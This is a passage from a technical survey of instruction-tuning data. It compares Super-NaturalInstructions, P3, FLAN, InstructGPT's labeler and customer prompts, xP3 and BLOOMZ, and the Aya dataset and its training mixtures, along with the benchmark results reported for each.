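A year later, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about five million records. The 88 contributors were students on a university course and NLP practitioners who answered a public call. They drew on existing datasets, intermediate annotation steps, and synthetic tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

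This collection is less closely tied to directions written for annotators. The organisers encouraged contributors to reuse the original directions "whenever available". Otherwise, contributors had to write a definition after the fact, as P3's contributors did. Reviewers still checked that an average speaker of the language could do the task from the definition. Wang and colleagues also simplified the schema by merging what to avoid and what to emphasise into the definition, which averages 56.6 words.

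Researchers generally ignore this difference in origin when they classify the datasets. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), for example, lists both Natural Instructions collections alongside FLAN and T0 as instruction tuning.

For testing, Wang and colleagues held out 12 task types, including entailment, coreference, title generation and grammar correction. These contain 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. They also removed from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test.

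Tk-Instruct is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on these tasks, and mTk-Instruct is a 13-billion-parameter multilingual version. By default their prompts contain the definition and two solved examples, so the main results are few-shot rather than zero-shot. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version, performance levelled off at 64 records per task but kept rising as the team added tasks. A smaller T5 model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

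### A definition beside a one-line template

The NLI dataset RTE appears in both Super-NaturalInstructions and P3. One P3 template, printed in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, is the premise followed by "Question: Does this imply that", the hypothesis, and "Yes or no?" The table covers the whole Super-NaturalInstructions definition part by part.

| Definition | What it specifies | Counterpart in the template |
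|---|---|---|
| "In this task, you're given two sentences." | The form of the input | None |
| "Indicate if the first sentence clearly entails the second sentence" | The relation to judge | "Does this imply that" |
| "(i.e., one can conclude the 2nd sentence by reading the 1st one)." | The meaning of "entails" | None |
| "Indicate your answer with "1" if the first sentence entails the second sentence," | One label and its meaning | "Yes" |
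| "otherwise answer with "0"." | The other label, for all remaining cases | "or no?" |

Both papers print the RTE record that pairs "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." with "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The correct answer is "No" in P3 and "0" in Super-NaturalInstructions. A model can guess from ordinary English that the answer to the yes/no question is "no", but it needs the task definition or solved examples to learn what "0" means here.

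Other definitions add exclusions and stricter output formats. The Natural Instructions version of Winogrande forbids answer words that don't appear in the question. The DROP definition limits each phrase to five words and requires dates in a form such as "11 Jan 1992". It also says the reader can "copy-paste" text, a detail left over from when it was written for human annotators. P3's template for DROP just asks for the answer.

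### What the lead over InstructGPT shows

Wang and colleagues reported that Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points on the English test tasks. InstructGPT is OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, trained partly on prompts from its users. *Self-Instruct* (2022), a study of instructions generated by a language model, repeats the test with definitions alone. The first column of scores below comes from Wang and colleagues and the second from *Self-Instruct*.

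| Model | Definition and two solved examples | Definition only |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5, 11B | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| T0, 11B | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on P3 | not tested | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | not tested | 49.5 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks (upper bound) | 74.3 | not tested |

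Without solved examples, Tk-Instruct's lead shrinks to 5.2 points. Both comparisons are slightly uneven. Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on only 20 records per task to save money, and could not check whether its training data overlapped with the test tasks, which would have given it an advantage. The metric, ROUGE-L, probably lowered InstructGPT's scores because it penalises extra words. For example, the answer "The second sentence is the cause" scores about 29 out of 100 if the reference is "cause". The metric is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though, since crowdworkers' judgments of several models followed ROUGE-L almost exactly.

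The two fine-tuned GPT-3 models give the most informative comparison, because they share a base model and were each trained on 50,000 records. The one trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 11.6 points higher than the one trained on P3 and 8.7 points higher than InstructGPT. *Self-Instruct* attributes the advantage of models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions to "similar instruction style and formatting".

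The ranking changed when the same study used 252 requests based on practical uses such as writing emails and programming. Human judges rated both fine-tuned GPT-3 models well below a third that was trained on synthetic instructions, and rated that one slightly below InstructGPT. Tk-Instruct's lead is therefore good evidence that training on hundreds of definitions prepares a model for new definitions in the same schema, but not that the model would follow users' requests better than InstructGPT.

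Even on its own benchmark, Tk-Instruct scored 12.3 points below the upper bound. Training on a little data from the test tasks closes most of such a gap, though the tasks are then no longer unseen. Gupta (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models Are Quick Learners with Instruction Equipped Data*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct further on 6% of the test tasks' training data and raised its score from 54.3 to 70.4. A T5 model of the same size trained on all of that data reached 71.0.

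### The format effect from both sides

T0 scored 32.3 when given solved examples, only 3.8 points more than a program that copies the answer from one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected that T0 did poorly because its training prompts differed from their instructions. The scoring may also have lowered T0's result. Sanh and colleagues had tested T0 by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, but Wang and colleagues let each model write freely, so a correct judgment written as "No" would score zero if the reference answer was "0".

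Conversely, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, found that mTk-Instruct did significantly worse on P3-style prompts than mT0, a model of the same size trained on a multilingual extension of P3. They attributed this to the fact that mTk-Instruct was trained on prompts with "Definition", "Input" and "Output" fields, while their own prompts imitate the way people communicate.

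*Unnatural Instructions* (2022), another study of synthetic instructions, gives figures for the English models. On P3-style prompts for six of T0's held-out datasets, a version of Tk-Instruct trained on definitions alone averaged 41.4%, barely above the untuned T5's 40.2%. T0's published medians on the same six datasets average about 63%, more than 20 points above Tk-Instruct. Tk-Instruct leads T0 by about 13 points on definitions.

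These models differ in their training tasks as well as their formats, so the effect of format is hard to isolate. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022) has the same problem. It reports that a model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions did poorly on prompts averaging about eleven words, but the tasks were also unfamiliar.

In *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on the same unseen tasks with two sets of prompts. With P3's prompts, the model produced the exact reference answer 6.6% of the time. After GPT-3.5 rewrote these prompts in the Super-NaturalInstructions schema, the model did so 29.2% of the time.

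The rewriting also added solved examples, which may matter more than the definitions. In a similar test with FLAN's prompts, Liang and colleagues used a simple rule that left the definition blank and filled in solved examples from FLAN's data. This raised exact matches from 18.1% to 32.0%. Rewriting the prompts with GPT-3.5, which included a definition, raised them to 33.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the examples and the familiar layout, and very little from the definition.

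The format effect is much weaker when training includes both formats. Liang and colleagues added P3 to the Super-NaturalInstructions training data and tested the resulting models on Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained with P3's original wording scored 38.8%, and the one trained with P3 rewritten to match Super-NaturalInstructions scored 39.4%. In *Unnatural Instructions*, adding freely worded paraphrases to training data in the Super-NaturalInstructions format raised accuracy on the P3-style prompts from 45.7% to 49.0% but lowered the score on Super-NaturalInstructions from 51.9 to 49.3.

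## InstructGPT: prompts from users and answers from labelers

For FLAN and T0, the answers already existed as dataset labels, and people wrote questions to fit them. OpenAI worked in the opposite order when it trained InstructGPT. Its customers sent text to GPT-3 through an API, an interface for using the model remotely, and OpenAI wanted the model to do what they asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected prompts and then had about 40 contractors, called labelers, write answers to them.

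Prompts of this kind are human-written instructions, meaning that a person wrote them as requests. The person may be a user who wants the result or a writer paid to make up requests. InstructGPT's training data contains prompts from both, and paid writers contributed far more of the prompts in the supervised stage.

### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted prompts that read like instructions, but people using the base GPT-3 rarely wrote them. They typed the beginning of a document for the model to continue. One example, which the researchers modelled on real usage, is a numbered list of boys' names that stops after "Theo".

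Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts, which were of three kinds. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote one instruction, such as a request for the sentiment of a tweet, together with several tweets and their answers. For "user-based" prompts, they worked from uses people had described in their applications for API access. Another labeler had first reduced those applications to vague tasks to keep the applicants anonymous.

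The first model trained on this material went into beta in January 2021. OpenAI then began collecting prompts from people who tried the beta models in the Playground, its web page for experimenting with models. It notified users there that it might train on what they typed. The team discarded prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from each user, and never split one user's prompts between training and test data.

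| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers thus wrote only 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the written answers as responses to prompts that customers submitted and does not mention the prompts that labelers wrote.

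Some of the labelers' prompts also look much like recast data. The team turned a few-shot instruction with *K* solved examples into *K* training records, each using one example as the question and putting the other *K* − 1 in front of it. Ouyang and colleagues call the shared wording a "template instruction". The figure of 11,295 therefore counts some instructions several times. They don't report how many, but the lengths suggest that it was common. Labelers' prompts average 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, while customers' prompts average 153 and the answers 88. A long prompt with a short answer is what you would expect from a row of solved examples followed by a label. The labelers invented the task and the tweets, so nothing here came from an existing dataset, but a reader could easily mistake such a record for a FLAN prompt with solved examples.

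Not all the customers' prompts were instructions. Some gave examples without stating the task, and others gave the start of a text to continue. One illustrative prompt reads "start with where". Labelers had to guess what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. So even when a prompt came from a real user, the answer in the training data reflects a labeler's interpretation of it.

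### Demonstrations, rankings and a reward

The first training step is ordinary SFT on the labelers' answers, with the same loss as for FLAN and T0. Training made sixteen passes over the data. The loss on held-out data stopped improving after the first pass, but people's ratings of the model's answers kept rising, so the likelihood of the reference answers was a poor guide to what people preferred.

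In the second step, labelers ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. This was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, altered to produce a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. For a pair in which the labeler preferred *y*_w to *y*_l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

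The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the labeler prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs of answers.

Recast tasks also played a small part in InstructGPT. Its reward model started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on public NLP datasets, including MNLI, BoolQ and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues say this was mostly for historical reasons and report similar results without that fine-tuning.

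The third step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π_SFT the supervised model it started from. The second term, with β set to 0.02, penalises answers that the supervised model would have found unlikely. Without it, the model could drift towards text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. No reference answer appears in the formula, so this step needs prompts but no written replies. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text prediction, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several NLP datasets. "InstructGPT" normally means the model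 trained with this addition.

### Recast data on customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well recast data prepares a model for such requests. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on the T0++ mixture. T0++ has 96 million examples and FLAN 1.2 million, so they sampled about a million from T0++ to make the datasets similar in size. The two models they chose to compare had each trained on 896,000 examples. Labelers then judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been in the training set.

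Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of four percentage points.

Both models trained on recast data got better ratings than plain GPT-3, but they only matched GPT-3 with a good few-shot text in front of each prompt. Two of the researchers had found that text in a competition in which each spent an hour trying out openings. This fits FLAN's own results, where instruction tuning often improved performance about as much as a handful of solved examples did.

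### Separating the data from the RLHF

InstructGPT differs from the FLAN and T0 models in its training data and its use of RLHF, so the 78% and 79% figures reflect both differences. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better comparison because it was trained on the labelers' answers without reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against the FLAN model | 78% | Data and RLHF |
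| InstructGPT against the T0 model | 79% | Data and RLHF |
| FLAN model against the SFT model | 29.8% | Data |
| T0 model against the SFT model | 26.8% | Data |
| InstructGPT against the SFT model | 73.4% | RLHF |

The recast data was therefore at a clear disadvantage even against a model trained without RLHF. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which understates a loss in about seven of ten comparisons.

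The win rates are too inconsistent to divide the 78% into a share for the data and a share for RLHF. The reward model's formula assumes that all answers sit on one scale of quality. On that assumption, a model that beats the SFT model 73.4% of the time should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time, ignoring ties, but labelers chose InstructGPT in only 78% of cases.

The amount of training can't explain the SFT model's lead. Its training made sixteen passes over 12,725 prompts, or about 204,000 examples, which is less than a quarter of the number used to train the FLAN and T0 models. More FLAN data would probably not have helped either, since the FLAN model's reward scores levelled off after 400,000 examples.

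The comparison also favored InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the training prompts: people trying out OpenAI's instruction models in the Playground. The test set used different customers from the training set but included the same kinds of task, such as brainstorming, which the SFT model had been trained on and the FLAN model had not. Super-NaturalInstructions similarly favored Tk-Instruct, which outperformed InstructGPT on that benchmark.

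The team also used the reward model to choose which version of FLAN, T0 and the SFT model to test, keeping the one whose answers scored highest. The "SFT-only" baseline therefore isn't wholly free of preference data, which helped determine how long it was trained. Using the same rule for all three models was fair in one respect, because it gave FLAN and T0 their best chance by that measure. However, most of the reward model's training comparisons involved answers from OpenAI's supervised models, so it may have scored answers in the style of FLAN or T0 less reliably.

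The two kinds of training set differ in their answers as well as their prompts, which is the main difficulty in using the comparison to decide what counts as instruction data. Many FLAN and T0 targets are a word or a phrase, whereas the labelers wrote their answers for the person asking, under guidance from OpenAI. The judges came from the same team of labelers. The SFT model may have won because it had seen requests like the customers', or because it had learned to reply in the way labelers liked. Separating these explanations would require another model, such as one trained on recast prompts with full replies in place of the original targets. The experiment is good evidence about FLAN and T0 as complete datasets, but weaker evidence about their instructions.

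Training on human-written requests did little to improve performance on standard NLP tasks. After SFT, GPT-3's zero-shot score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 on DROP and from 64.3 to 57.7 on SQuADv2 (both scores measure word overlap with the correct answer). Its accuracy on the NLI dataset RTE rose only from 56.3% to 57.0%, while InstructGPT reached 66.8%. The much smaller T0 had a median accuracy of 81.2%, though with different prompts.

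Ouyang and colleagues looked at requests that were rare in training, such as questions about code and prompts in other languages, but only through hand-picked examples. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT answered mostly in English but kept the Swedish word for frog, "groda".

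### What the customers asked for

Labelers also sorted the customers' prompts by use. The first two columns below give their results for the reward model's prompts. The third lists the closest match among the task clusters Wei and colleagues used to group FLAN's datasets. These matches are approximate and do not come from either paper.

| Use | Share of prompts | Closest FLAN clusters |
|---|---|---|
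| Generation | 45.6% | Struct-to-text (turning structured data into sentences) |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Closed-book question answering |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | None |
| Chat | 8.4% | None |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translation |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarisation |
| Classification | 3.5% | NLI, sentiment, paraphrase, coreference |
| Other | 3.5% | None |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Reading comprehension |
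| Extraction | 1.9% | None |

OpenAI's and Google's names for question-answering tasks can be confusing. OpenAI uses "open" for questions that come without a source text, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, while Google calls this task "closed-book". OpenAI's "closed" questions usually come with a text that contains the answer, a task Google calls reading comprehension.

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the prompts, and generation and brainstorming about 57%. FLAN's emphasis is nearly the reverse. In four of its twelve clusters, the model mostly picks a label or an option, a kind of task that accounts for 3.5% of what customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to researchers favouring tasks that a program can score when they build public datasets. A program can check "entailment" against a label, but it can't easily judge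 five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

Even where the categories match, users often ask for more than the datasets provide. One illustrative classification prompt asks for a sarcasm rating from 1 to 10 and an explanation. Another tells the model to act as a stern professor, decide whether a paper lacks an important citation, and point to the sentences that need one. A dataset of sarcasm labels could supply the rating but not the explanation. Ouyang and colleagues give this kind of variety in real users' inputs as their second reason for InstructGPT's lead, since a public dataset can hardly match it.

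The percentages describe only people experimenting in the Playground. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The team left out data from customers who had built the API into working products, which would have excluded a company that sorts thousands of support messages a day. Some Playground users were in effect writing templates and filling them in, as the FLAN team did. If a customer pasted one tweet after another under the same long instruction, the prompts shared an opening and the team kept few of them. The 3.5% for classification is therefore a share of distinct requests from one group of users, and classification may have made up much more of the API's total traffic.

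Ouyang and colleagues wrote that tasks from NLP datasets represent "a kind of instruction" that a language model should be able to carry out, and that the broadest instruction-following model would combine such datasets with data like InstructGPT's, as several later training mixtures did. They objected to the coverage of recast datasets. In its announcement, OpenAI similarly called the FLAN and T0 data "not fully representative" of how people use deployed models.

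### ChatGPT and the popular meaning

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022. The deployed models were updated versions trained by a slightly different method, so outsiders who tested "InstructGPT" through the API were using a model similar to the one in the paper, but not the same one. Among researchers, "instruction tuning" kept its older meaning for the rest of the year. For example, a Princeton lecture from autumn 2022 presented it as FLAN's method, which used public datasets and hand-written templates.

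OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT at the end of November as a sibling of InstructGPT, which it described as a model trained to follow an instruction and "provide a detailed response". It trained ChatGPT using the same methods with new data. People wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI then mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it had converted into dialogues. Human-written data can thus also be recast in a new format while the requests stay the same.

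ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week. AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) repeated OpenAI's description of InstructGPT almost word for word. For most people, ChatGPT was the first model they had used that was trained to follow instructions, and it replied at length to whatever they typed. A model that answers "yes" or "entailment" does not fit the idea of an instruction-following model that they formed from it, even if it was trained on many instructions.

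*Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, spring 2023) calls instruction tuning a key factor in ChatGPT's success and cites the FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT papers together as examples of it. Ji and colleagues say that the early models trained on recast datasets could solve NLP tasks but still struggled with people's general instructions, and that models truly began to understand such instructions only with methods like RLHF. OpenAI's own results don't support giving RLHF all the credit, since the SFT model had already beaten the FLAN and T0 models without it. Ji and colleagues also trained their own models without RLHF, using requests and answers generated by ChatGPT, and tested them on twelve kinds of use, eight of which match OpenAI's categories.

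They also started from Bloomz, which other researchers had already fine-tuned on a large multilingual collection of recast datasets, and called it their "base model". In 2021, that earlier fine-tuning would itself have been called instruction tuning.

The older usage continued. *The Flan Collection* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defines instruction tuning as fine-tuning on a collection of NLP tasks formatted with instructions. That July, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) listed T0, with its templates, under instruction tuning with "manually created datasets". By then, readers could no longer tell from the term "instruction-tuned" alone whether a model had been trained on requests like those in OpenAI's Playground.

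## xP3 and Aya: templates and human-written prompts in many languages

In November 2022, the BigScience project published xP3, a multilingual successor to P3. Templates for multilingual data require a choice of language for the instructions, and BigScience mostly left them in English. Fifteen months later, the Aya project asked fluent speakers to write templates in their own languages, and also to write requests and answers from scratch. Both projects fine-tuned the same base model, so their results can be used to compare training on recast datasets alone with training on a mixture that includes human-written requests.

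### xP3 and its English instructions

Muennighoff and colleagues built xP3 by adding 30 multilingual datasets to P3, the template collection behind T0. They use "multitask finetuning" and "instruction tuning" as synonyms for their training method, citing the T0 paper for the first term and the FLAN paper for the second.

The collection covers 46 languages and is 39% English. It adds tasks that P3 lacked, including translation, text simplification and writing programs. The team copied the balance of languages from the pretraining data of BLOOM, BigScience's own model. As a result, some languages appear in only a few kinds of task. Twi, which is spoken in Ghana, appears only in translation examples.

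xP3 puts English templates around text in any language. A Spanish record from a paraphrase dataset has two Spanish sentences, an English question about them and an English answer. The team also made a variant, xP3mt, by translating the templates with Google's translation service, where the same record has a Spanish question and the answer "Sí". Datasets that involve two languages, such as one that asks for an English summary of a Spanish text, kept their English templates in xP3mt.

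The team fine-tuned BLOOM on xP3 to produce BLOOMZ, and mT5 to produce mT0. BLOOM is a family of decoder-only models with up to 176 billion parameters. mT5 is a multilingual relative of T5, pretrained on 101 languages, with up to 13 billion parameters. The team also fine-tuned versions on P3 alone or on xP3mt.

The training code also corrected for the length of answers, which the plain SFT loss does not do. Muennighoff and colleagues divided each example's loss by the number of tokens *T* in its answer:

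$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A one-word label then has the same weight as a translated paragraph.

### Gains on held-out tasks, and in languages outside the training data

Muennighoff and colleagues held out NLI, coreference and sentence completion, three of the four tasks that T0's creators had held out. They drew five prompts at random for each test dataset and reported the median score. Untuned BLOOM scored close to chance. Fine-tuning it on P3, which is all in English, raised its score on multilingual sentence completion by more than half. Fine-tuning on xP3 instead produced even higher scores, including on the English tests, although most of xP3 is not in English. They attribute this to xP3's additional tasks and prompts.

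They also tested the models on languages missing from the fine-tuning data. mT5 had been pretrained on the languages used to test mT0, but those used to test BLOOMZ had not been deliberately included in either pretraining or fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent with English prompts. XNLI is a multilingual NLI dataset, XCOPA and XStoryCloze test completion, and XWinograd tests coreference.

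| Dataset | Guessing | BLOOMZ, languages in xP3 | BLOOMZ, languages never intentionally included | mT0, languages in xP3 | mT0, languages in pretraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.3 | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| XCOPA | 50.0 | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| XStoryCloze | 50.0 | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| XWinograd | 50.0 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

The columns average over different languages, so small gaps mean little. Still, mT0 did about as well in languages outside xP3 as in those inside it, except on XCOPA. The benefits of training on recast tasks evidently carry over to other languages the model has already been trained on. BLOOMZ's scores dropped much more in languages it had barely been trained on, and on XCOPA it was only four points above guessing.

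BLOOM's pretraining corpus contained some text in these languages, even though they were "never intentionally included". The team sampled 1% of the documents and found Thai in 0.006% of the sentences, which they extrapolate to about 20 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. They also asked whether a model could solve XNLI without understanding the language, for example by predicting entailment when the hypothesis shares more letters with the premise. In Thai, turning one sentence into the other took an average of 79 character edits for entailment and 82 for contradiction, a difference too small to explain the scores. They conjecture that the models learn abilities that aren't specific to any task or language.

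The language of the prompt made a large difference on XNLI. On the same records, BLOOMZ scored 53.0% with English prompts, 40.4% with prompts volunteers had translated into the records' language, and 37.6% with machine-translated prompts, which is not far above guessing. Training on xP3mt raised the score with the volunteers' translations to 43.9% but lowered the score with English prompts to 49.0%. On XStoryCloze, machine-translated prompts lowered BLOOMZ's score by less than a point. This fits the FLAN team's view that an instruction adds little when the task is to continue a text. An NLI prompt, by contrast, has to specify which judgement to make and which words to answer with. Translating a template presumably changes the answer words as well as the question, so the drop on XNLI may not come from the question alone.

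### Short targets and short answers

During fine-tuning, the models' scores on understanding tasks such as NLI kept rising, while their scores on generation tasks (translation and summarisation) jumped at first and then fell. Muennighoff and colleagues inspected the output and found that it was too short.

The effect extended to programming. On HumanEval, where a model completes Python functions from their descriptions, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems with a single attempt and BLOOMZ 12.1%. BLOOMZ's solutions averaged 144 characters and BLOOM's 247, so BLOOMZ used about 42% fewer. The paper's main text mistakenly gives this reduction as 70%, which is about how much more BLOOM wrote than BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ also wrote almost no comments, averaging 0.04 per solution against BLOOM's 0.69.

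BLOOMZ must have learned this brevity from the non-code part of xP3, where most targets are a single sentence or less. The code can't be the source, because its targets average 531 characters and 0.85 comments.

A model stops writing when it produces a special end marker, and fine-tuning trains it to produce that marker after each target. If the marker is one token, it accounts for half of the terms in the loss when the answer is a single token, and for one term in 492 when the answer has 491 tokens. Since the length correction gives both examples the same total weight, the term for stopping weighs 246 times as much in the short example. Training on millions of such short examples therefore favors stopping early, whatever the prompt asks for.

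The team tried several remedies on a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters. They tested it on translating legal documents between English and French, where the reference translations average 1,965 characters.

| Change | Fine-tuning tokens | Average output, in characters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 billion | 122 | 0.00 |
| Stop fine-tuning earlier | 6 billion | 155 | 0.00 |
| Drop the length correction | 13 billion | 364 | 0.06 |
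| Add tasks with long answers | 13 billion | 136 | 0.06 |
| Force at least 768 tokens at test time | 13 billion | 3,072 | 9.05 |

The last change involves no training. The researchers set the probability of the end marker to zero until the output reached the required length, and the score rose by nine points.

Part of that gain comes from BLEU's penalty for short outputs. If an output's length *c* is less than the reference length *r*, BLEU multiplies the score for matching words by exp(1 − *r*/*c*). For an output of 122 characters and a reference of 1,965, the multiplier is less than one millionth, so the model would have scored zero even if every word it wrote had been right. The nine-point gain therefore shows that the model kept some ability to translate after fine-tuning, which stopping early had hidden, though 9.05 is still a low score.

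Dropping the length correction tripled the length of the output but lowered accuracy by 10% on the understanding tasks used to monitor training, so the team kept the correction. Instead, they stopped training the final models early (after about 2 billion tokens for the largest BLOOMZ), added tasks with long answers, and advised users to set a minimum output length. The FLAN team had also needed a minimum length to get their model to write a story about a carrot.

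Templates can use long answers as targets, but most of the datasets that researchers chose to recast for xP3 contained only short ones. One task that the team added gives the model a headline and uses the whole news article as the target. Templates like this need datasets that contain long, well-written text.

Like a base model, BLOOMZ also sometimes continued a prompt before answering it. Its training format separated a prompt from its answer with only a space, so if a user typed "Translate to English: Je t'aime" without a full stop, the model might add more French before translating.

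### Aya's human-written pairs

Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab, ran Aya as an open project for about a year. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered to write prompts and answers in their own languages, edit existing ones and rate each other's work. The dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, and about 2% of it is English.

| How the pair began | Number of pairs |
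|---|---|
| A contributor wrote it from scratch | 138,844 |
| A contributor edited another contributor's pair | 43,641 |
| A contributor edited a record from a templated dataset | 11,013 |
| A contributor edited a record from a machine-translated dataset | 7,757 |
| A contributor edited a record from xP3 | 2,859 |

Contributors thus wrote about 89% of the pairs themselves, while the other 21,629 started as recast or translated data. The organisers accepted an edited pair if the changes to its prompt and answer totalled at least five characters. A lightly corrected template example could therefore enter a dataset that its creators describe as human-curated. The organisers also kept the originals of edited pairs, so some requests appear twice in slightly different words.

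Most of these requests are more like the ones OpenAI's labelers made up for InstructGPT than the ones its customers sent. Contributors wrote both the requests and the responses to earn points on a leaderboard and get their languages represented, not because they needed answers. One Malay pair consists of a question about what nasi lemak is and a three-sentence explanation of the dish. Telugu speakers added as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find. Recasting or translating English datasets would not have supplied these examples.

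Some contributors were unsure what a prompt was. The organisers found that one person, who submitted 3,684 entries, had been using a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, as in base-model pretraining. Participation was also very uneven. In twelve languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, and a single volunteer wrote all the Zulu. The variety expected of human-written requests depends on having many writers.

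The answers were long partly because the organisers introduced a quality score halfway through the project and urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Editing lengthened answers by 25% on average.

Contributors also rated existing data with a thumbs up or thumbs down, approving about 81% of Aya's original pairs and about 50% of xP3's. However, the raters were judging their own community's work, under guidelines that favoured full answers and that xP3 was never meant to meet.

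The larger Aya Collection adds recast and translated data, for a total of 513 million examples in 114 languages. Fluent speakers wrote templates for 44 datasets with PromptSource, the software that P3's contributors had used. A translation model converted another 19 English datasets into 101 languages. The organisers left out datasets that might yield one-word answers. Singh and colleagues count all this material as instruction-tuning data, whether a person wrote the request or a program filled in a template.

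### The audit of xP3x

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained the model that goes with the data in *Aya Model*. They started from the 13-billion-parameter mT5, which was also the base of the largest mT0. mT5 was old by then, but no other open model covered as many languages.

They also wanted recast data in all of mT5's 101 languages, so they drew on xP3x, an extension of xP3 to 277 languages. Before using it, they had reviewers inspect every template, with three sample records for each task in a dataset. At least two people reviewed each template, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers recommended removing a template if its answers were very short or empty, if it was a slightly edited copy of another, or if its examples had grammatical or structural errors.

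The audit removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the others, but only 19.7% of the English examples and 18.3% of the rest, so the discarded templates had produced fewer examples on average than those kept. The remaining instructions were 7.0% longer in English and 16.8% longer in other languages. Üstün and colleagues attribute this to the large share of public collections made up of academic datasets, which tend to have short answers.

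More careful writing could have prevented the near-copies and the errors, but not the short answers, because P3's guidelines had asked for targets that contained only the answer. Aya's reviewers were therefore removing templates partly for a property that P3's organisers had wanted. A bare label suits a researcher scoring a classifier, but Aya's creators wanted a model that people could talk to.

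### Three mixtures

Üstün and colleagues trained three versions of the model, each on 25 million examples, and varied how much of the training came from each source. The table gives the shares in per cent.

| Source | Human-heavy | Translation-heavy | Template-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Aya's own templates | 4 | 1.5 | 10 |
| xP3x after the audit | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Other public datasets | 6 | 3.5 | 10 |
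| Translated datasets | 30 | 47.5 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Command | 15 | 22.5 | 10 |

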